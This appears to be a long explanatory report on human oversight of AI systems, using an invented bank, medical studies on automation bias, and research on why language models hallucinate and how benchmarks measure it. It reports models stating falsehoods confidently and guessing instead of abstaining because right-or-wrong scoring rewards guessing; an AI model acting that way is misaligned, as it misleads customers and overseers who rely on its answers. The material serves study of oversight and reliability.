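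A loan officer can be fully aware of automation bias and still miss an error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise how unevenly the Act divides responsibility between the provider and the organisation using the system. A software company can add an on-screen warning, but the bank decides how many files an officer must finish each day. Compliance would also be hard to test, because an inspector can check that a stop button works but not whether a tired officer will press it.

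### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as the invented bank's loan officer does with draft decisions. A person on the loop monitors a running system and can step in, as a supervisor might while the assistant chats with customers. In-the-loop review can in principle stop every error, but it takes staff time for every output. On-the-loop monitoring takes much less staff time, but some errors reach customers before anyone sees them, and the supervisor depends on alarms that may not go off. Article 14 does not specify which to use, but it requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk and autonomy.

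### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

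| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These figures compare readings with right and wrong AI suggestions and include no baseline without AI, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers. He also cites an experiment in which physicians did about equally badly when the same wrong advice came from a human expert, so the problem may be how people take advice in general.

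In a newer study, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues had 10 readers examine 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it.

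A reader can examine and dismiss a false mark, but she has no mark to check when the AI misses something. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* suggests that readers need experience to dismiss false marks. Of the brain scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when they read alone but only 23% with AI. The most experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings. These results suggest that bank officers will find it harder to notice a debt that the assistant left out of its summary than one that it invented.

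### Teams compared with the better member

Studies of single tasks can't show whether adding a person usually helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

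The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment found both patterns with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
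| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight becomes less useful for improving accuracy as models outperform the staff who check them. The hotel-review figures also show how a team's result can mislead a manager who hasn't tested the AI alone, because a rise in staff accuracy from 55% to 69% would look like a success.

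Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, which the researchers had AI agents find and read. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These averages cover very different tasks, so they can't predict how well one bank's officers will check one assistant.

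### People checking a language model

In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a 2023 model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access to the model scored lower than the model alone, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

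Another trial tested the opposite mistake, following wrong AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The researchers gave one group normal suggestions from a language model and the other group suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Physicians given the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately, even though they could choose whether to consult the model. The training didn't prevent this, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped at all.

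The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch such errors. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 update, people improved more when the AI gave explanations, but the researchers call this finding exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Even if the effect is real, people may not have caught more errors, since an explanation that makes them accept everything the AI suggests will raise their scores whenever the AI is usually right. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

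Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. For the bank, a link to the line on the pay slip that the income figure came from would probably be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the applicant's income is $130,000. An officer who sees the word "bonus" next to the number can find the error in seconds.

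### Why AI helped in Swedish breast screening

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers found with AI would never have caused harm.

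The task was narrower than diagnosis from a written case. The software marked a spot that a radiologist could examine and judge. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and Sánchez suggests this may be why physicians gained so little from GPT-4.

The workflow also differed. In the Swedish programme, the AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists, so second readings went to those more likely to show cancer. In the 2023 experiment, radiologists saw a proposed answer before giving their own. The Swedish radiologists were doing their normal job, while the 2023 participants included beginners. Experience reduced automation bias in that experiment but didn't remove it, so it can explain only part of the difference in results.

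The Swedish result is also compatible with automation bias, because the AI may have been right often enough to outweigh it. Suppose radiologists without AI find 74% of 1,000 cancers. With AI, they find 85% of the cancers it marks but only 39% (the figure from Chen's study) of those it misses. If the AI marks 900, they find 765 of those and 39 of the other 100, or 80% in total. If it marks only 650, the same share as in Chen's test set, where it missed 14 of 40 cancers, they find 69%, which is fewer than without AI. With these figures, which are partly invented, AI stops helping once it misses more than about 24% of cancers. A bank could make the same calculation for its own assistant, using errors found in past files.

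### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch errors only if she could do the job herself, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published the study in 2025, and Zhou (2025) summarises it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

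The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the two periods could explain the drop. The share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the rate rather than lowered it, since doctors find more adenomas in men. But Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28% of examinations before AI, 27% with it and 27% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 32% to 40% with AI, then fell to 36%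 afterwards. That final rate was not clearly different from the initial 32% once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest growths, which doctors might be most likely to miss if they had become less attentive. A bank whose AI assistant fails for an afternoon is closer to the Polish case, because its officers would have to work unaided on a day when they had been relying on AI. The bank can test how they would cope by giving them a few files without an AI draft every month.

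### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that most people can't perform the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. The rules nevertheless reassure the public, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool more easily by promising that a person will make the final decision. If something goes wrong, a caseworker gets the blame instead of the managers who bought the tool or the company that sold it.

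Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency went ahead.

Imperfect review still catches some errors, but this answers only part of Green's argument, which concerns tools that an agency would not have dared to use without a reviewer. Reviewers also do more than correct errors. An applicant can tell a person something the file leaves out, and many people think they are owed a hearing before a serious decision, even if a machine would be more accurate. This is a good reason to keep a right of appeal, but it doesn't justify having an officer sign hundreds of drafts she has no time to read.

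The AI Act partly addresses Green's concerns, since it recognises automation bias and treats oversight as one of several requirements, along with accuracy and data quality. But it does not require a provider or a bank to show what share of errors its reviewers catch. Green seems right to propose that organisations should have to produce such evidence, most of which would not be expensive to collect.

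### Ten thousand outputs a day

Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Reviewers then catch 120 of the 200 daily errors and miss 80. Over 250 working days, 20,000 errors reach customers, even though a person approved each one.

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors a day | Share caught | Errors that pass |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
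| 2% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 2% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30% | 35 |

Halving the model's error rate reduces uncaught errors as much as raising the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 80%. In the last row, reviewers catch half as large a share of errors, but fewer errors pass because the model makes so many fewer.

Reviewers would probably get worse, because people are bad at finding rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

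Time also limits human review. Checking 10,000 outputs at two minutes each takes 333 hours, so finishing in one eight-hour day would require about 42 people. Ten people would have 29 seconds per output to finish in the same day. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 computer-flagged claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system was a simple tool for speeding up payment of common, low-cost claims.

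A second reviewer who also caught 60% would reduce the 80 errors to 32, but only if the two reviewers missed errors independently. Both would see the same persuasive draft, so they would probably miss many of the same errors. Concentrating on risky outputs, as the Swedish programme did, may work better. If the bank could identify 2,000 outputs that contained 160 of the 200 errors, reviewers could spend five times as long on each. They might then catch 90% of those 160, and only 56 of the 200 errors would pass. But if the bank's selection were no better than chance, the 2,000 outputs would contain about 40 errors, and about 164 would pass. The bank should therefore also check a random sample of the outputs it considers safe.

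### Designing and measuring oversight

The catch rate of 60% is an assumption, but a bank can measure its own by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into luggage scans. The bank could add 100 realistic mistakes to drafts over a month, such as a bonus counted as salary or a missing debt, and record how many its officers find. If they find 60, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. With only 20 planted errors, the range would be about twice as wide. Before a decision goes out, the software has to remove any planted error that the officer missed. The bank should also count how often officers reject correct drafts, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

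Officers can also record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs that made people think first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least. An early judgement also leaves a record of what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, published in June 2026, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. They changed their ratings about as often because the output showed them something they had overlooked as because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Judging first takes much of the time the AI was meant to save, so a bank might require it only for large loans and a random sample of others.

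A workload limit protects the time reviewers need for checking. A bank can work out how long a careful check takes, set a daily maximum for each officer and look into approvals that took only a few seconds. More AI output can also add to the reviewer's work. In Chen's study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Override rates are easy to measure but hard to interpret. A low rate may mean that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them. The planted errors, or a careful second check of a sample, can show which is true. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and officers change only 1%, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. A high rate isn't necessarily good, because officers may be replacing correct drafts with their own mistakes. The bank therefore also needs to check whether the changes were right. Sánchez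 proposes tracking disagreement between doctors and AI as a safety measure, but nobody has yet tested whether this disagreement predicts harm.

These measurements don't help if the people who see a problem can't act on it, as JPMorgan's model reviewers found. A bank can decide in advance when to stop the assistant, for instance when the catch rate falls below 50% or after three similar errors in a day, and let the officer on duty stop it without asking the manager whose targets depend on it. Article 14 requires a stop to leave the system in a safe state. For loan decisions, that should mean that waiting applications go to a person and are not refused by default. A system that acts on its own is harder to stop. An assistant that can transfer money, for example, may finish before anyone reads the alarm. A short delay on large payments would give the supervisor time to cancel them.

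## Why language models state falsehoods confidently, and how often

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a generative model, usually made with no sign of doubt. An officer checking an AI draft has few clues that a sentence is false when it reads just like a true one. Courts began dealing with hallucinations in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT introduced language models to the wider public.

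### Invented cases and a wrong airfare

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The judge said lawyers could use AI but had to make sure their filings were accurate.

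In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages to a customer who had relied on a wrong answer from its chatbot. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but a page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it, so the ruling matters for language models even though this chatbot may not have been one. The conversation took place in November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal never learned how the chatbot worked.

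Invented citations have kept appearing in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with them, and it had passed 500 entries by late 2025. The database can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write or how many false citations went unnoticed.

### Contradicting a source and contradicting the world

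*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. ChatGPT's invented cases were extrinsic. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted a document that the company had already written, which would be an intrinsic hallucination if the system had retrieved that document, because retrieved documents are part of the prompt.

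Suppose the invented bank's policy document gives an early repayment fee of 1%. If the assistant answers 2%, it contradicts its source. If the bank raised the fee to 2% last week and nobody updated the document, an answer of 1% matches the source but is false. Software that compares answers with documents would flag 2% in both cases, although it is right in the second. If the assistant adds that customers can repay without notice, which the document doesn't mention, that claim is unsupported even if it is true.

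The two kinds also need different tests. A tester can check an answer against a source using only that source, but checking it against the world requires someone who knows the truth.

### Why predicting text produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of their theory in *Nature*, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The theory begins with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It shows that a model can produce falsehoods after this stage even if every sentence in its training data was true.

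The main idea is that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Anyone with a language model can turn it into a judge of validity by looking up the probability it gives to a text and accepting the text if the probability is high enough. If the model makes a poor judge, it must also make mistakes as a writer. The theorem states this as

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

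- V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible but false ones, and |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each;
- err is the chance that a text written by the model is in E;
- err_iiv is the share of mistakes the model makes as a judge on an "is it valid?" test, in which half the texts are true ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from E, and the judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|;
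- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the texts it would accept and the share of real training text that those texts make up.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a judge can make, one of which is to accept a false text. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The false texts that the judge accepts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

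The other mistake is to reject a true text. Suppose rejected texts make up 30% of real training text. If the model is calibrated, it also gives about 30% of its probability to texts that the judge rejects. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for very little of that 30% and the rest must go to false texts.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one. The judge gets half the test wrong, so err_iiv is 0.5, and it accepts nothing, so δ is zero. With one valid date and 364 false ones, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

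The theorem is useful only when δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model assigned too much or too little total probability to the texts it rates as likely, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes towards that correction.

### Facts that appear only once

This theory also gives an estimate of how many errors to expect about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. In their simplified setting, with a probability of at least 99%,

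err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, then with 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, because the correction for chance is larger.

The formula builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a random sample are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further statements will be about people who don't appear in the sample at all. A model trained on that sample has no information about those people's birthdays. By contrast, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training data repeat it many times.

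Rarity doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real ones usually appear many times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest this happens because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Invented court cases may have a similar cause.

Some mistakes come from how a model represents text. In the 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each of the ten times it was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Models can also repeat errors in their training data.

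### What the theorem leaves open

This result does not prove that language models will always hallucinate, though people sometimes read it that way. A model that answers "I don't know" to every birthday question never states a falsehood, and the theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. It gives all its probability to "I don't know", while the training data give the date, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

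Kalai and colleagues wrote that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining but no further training. They described a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise declines to answer. It would never hallucinate, but few people would find it useful. Developers have to decide how often a model should decline to answer, which the theorem does not specify.

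In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucination is inevitable for every model. They list all possible models and all possible questions, then define the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. But these "true" answers are chosen only to make the listed models wrong, so the argument doesn't show that models must be wrong about fees, birthdays or any other real fact. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever that isn't the true answer.

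Their argument about undecidable problems is better grounded. No program can correctly tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, so a model that must answer yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes. Again, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the model can't give a third answer.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models to be more truthful, which reduces hallucinations. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that the remaining ones persist partly because of how people score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit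 at most.

They also tested how this scoring affects an attempt to reduce hallucinations. Four models from 2025 answered the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The researchers then had each model answer every question twice and judge whether the answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted. Otherwise, the model abstained. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting the published scores.

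| Model | Correct, one answer | Correct, with the check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of all four. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave it out. If scoring deducted one point for each wrong answer, the check would improve every model's score.

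This shows that accuracy is a bad way to choose between versions of a model, but not how much accuracy scores have influenced developers. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, already ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. It could train its models accordingly, whatever the public leaderboards reward. The incentive is probably real, but benchmark makers are not solely to blame for it.

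### How a model comes to answer or decline

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku looked at what happens inside a model when it gets a question it can't answer, which neither the theorem nor the scoring argument describes. The study found one mechanism, in which some internal features lead the model to decline questions by default, and other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress the first group. The model therefore answered a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined one about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, it answered that Batkin played chess.

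This mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Anthropic's explanation is that his name was familiar enough to stop the model from declining to answer, but the model lacked information about his papers.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used some questions that have no definite answer and others whose accompanying documents lacked a needed fact, mixed with answerable ones. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the likeliest token that would begin an answer with its score for the likeliest token that would begin an abstention:

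margin = highest answer score − highest abstention score

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions they couldn't answer. On average, though, it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

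The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that shape the margin, by learning which parts they could turn down without changing the margin. About 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. When the researchers moderately strengthened the second group, the share of unanswerable questions that models tried to answer fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions they declined rose from 32% to 42%.

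The parts of the model that favour answering apparently also help it tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so they don't simply work against the parts that favour abstaining. When the researchers removed the parts that favour answering, 32% of decisions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3% switched the other way.

The two studies seem to disagree, since Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default, whereas the small models leaned towards answering first. They examined different models and questions, so both may be right. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, a mistake that a bank's customers would probably see more often.

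### Accuracy, abstention and hallucination rate

Suppose three models each receive 1,000 questions. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those it answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 600 | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong | 350 | 120 | 10 |
| Abstained | 50 | 380 | 940 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Coverage | 95% | 62% | 6% |
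| Selective risk | 37% | 19% | 17% |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 24% | 1% |
| Net score | 25 | 38 | 4 |

A has the highest accuracy, B the highest net score and C the lowest hallucination rate. C is nearly useless, though, because it declines to answer almost everything.

The last two rows use the definitions from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built it from 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. The models have no documents or web search, and their instructions say that it is better to abstain than to give a wrong answer. Another AI model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. For a question whose answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partly correct. The test's two main measures are

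hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures what a model does when it fails to give the right answer, not how often a user will get a false one. Model A's rate of 88% corresponds to 35 wrong answers per 100 questions.

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A student might accept that exchange, but a bank that quotes fees probably shouldn't. A model that always abstained would score zero, which would have placed it fourth when the test came out in November 2025, because only three of the 36 models tested scored higher.

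### Rates for the leading models of late 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus, and the highest accuracy was 39%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed the questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on this version, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%.

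These two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions. Since it failed to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate was about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had a hallucination rate of only 26% in 2025. But its accuracy was just 16%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, nearly twice Fable 5.2's share, even though Fable 5.2 was tested on a harder set. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would therefore prefer the model that gave wrong answers more often.

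Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate in the new version, 4%, so each was wrong on at most 4% of all the questions. A bank that worries more about false answers than unanswered questions might choose one of them over Fable 5.2. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, but it is too small a model to choose for its knowledge.

Newer models don't always have lower hallucination rates. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). It answered more questions correctly but also more incorrectly, and the two models' net scores were level. But a model can guess less without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's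 GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

OpenAI's own figures for the same two models are far lower. According to Fortune (2026), an early version of OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A few hours later OpenAI changed the rates to 2% and 9.4%, and it kept changing them after that. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. The first change made Astra's relative improvement look larger, because its hallucination rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

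The same model can have a hallucination rate of 2% on one test and 51% on another, and both figures can be correct. AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions, allows no web search and leaves correct answers out of the calculation. A company can get a lower rate by choosing easier questions and counting errors as a share of all answers. A buyer who sees only a 2% hallucination rate therefore can't tell how the model would do on their own questions.

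A bank that gives its assistant policy documents also needs to test whether the answers are faithful to them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers one test of faithfulness to a source, the HHEM leaderboard, alongside AA-Omniscience. The software company Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, has models summarise articles and uses another model to detect claims that the articles don't support. On the original set of short articles, the best models had hallucination rates below 2%. In November 2025 Vectara introduced longer and harder articles, and several leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had rates above 10%. Newer models have since replaced those, but the difference shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on the length and difficulty of the documents.

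Even a low hallucination rate may be too high for some work. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal tasks with the legal software company Harvey, in which a piece of work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. That standard seems right for a document that a lawyer will file in court.

### Questions with a missing detail

Most benchmarks use complete questions, but a customer may ask "What's the fee?" without saying which loan. Sadi and colleagues tested how models handle such questions. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that didn't name the person or thing it was about. For example, in a question about which tribe Geronimo led, they replaced his name with "this chief". Five open-weight models answered both versions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

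| | Complete question | Detail missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coverage | 98.3% | 66.3% |
| Correct, among all questions | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong, among all questions | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Wrong, among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |

When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time, which was usually the best response, and guessed the rest of the time. The error rate among attempted answers rose by 13 percentage points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly fell slightly because the models attempted fewer. Differences in which questions the models attempted don't fully explain the rise. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it was right only on the complete version in 97 and right only on the incomplete version in 20.

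The effect varied between models. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 42% to 60% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 41% to 44% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The wording of an answer gave little warning of a mistake. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but 40% of unhedged answers were wrong too. When a detail was missing, only 6% of attempted answers mentioned the gap or stated what the model had assumed.

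Sadi and colleagues see this as the behaviour that accuracy-only scoring would produce. The results fit that theory but don't test it, because nobody trained one set of models with such scoring and another set without it.

Other features of the experiment may have raised the error rates. Fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, and without these questions the error rates were 34.1% and 48.8%. Some of the other questions came from a benchmark designed to trick models into repeating common myths. The researchers turned reasoning off or used its lowest available setting and asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Answers containing "likely" or "generally" counted as unhedged. The study included no commercial models, so its results can't be used to estimate the rates for Fable 5.2 or Astra.

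The initial scoring was also flawed. Two of the researchers marked the answers and agreed on correctness 92.5% of the time, but both had counted many requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later AI-assisted review changed 247 labels. A bank testing its own assistant could easily make the same mistake and penalise the assistant for asking a customer which loan she meant.

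## Detecting and reducing hallucinations before and after release

Even the best models of late 2026 state some falsehoods. A bank that uses one has to decide how many false answers it can accept and how many questions it is willing to leave unanswered to avoid them.

### A score that makes guessing unprofitable

An exam can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. A model with a chance p of being right can expect this many points from answering:

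p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only if p, the model's confidence that its answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. If the bank thinks giving a customer a wrong fee does nine times as much harm as giving the right one does good, it should set t at 0.9.

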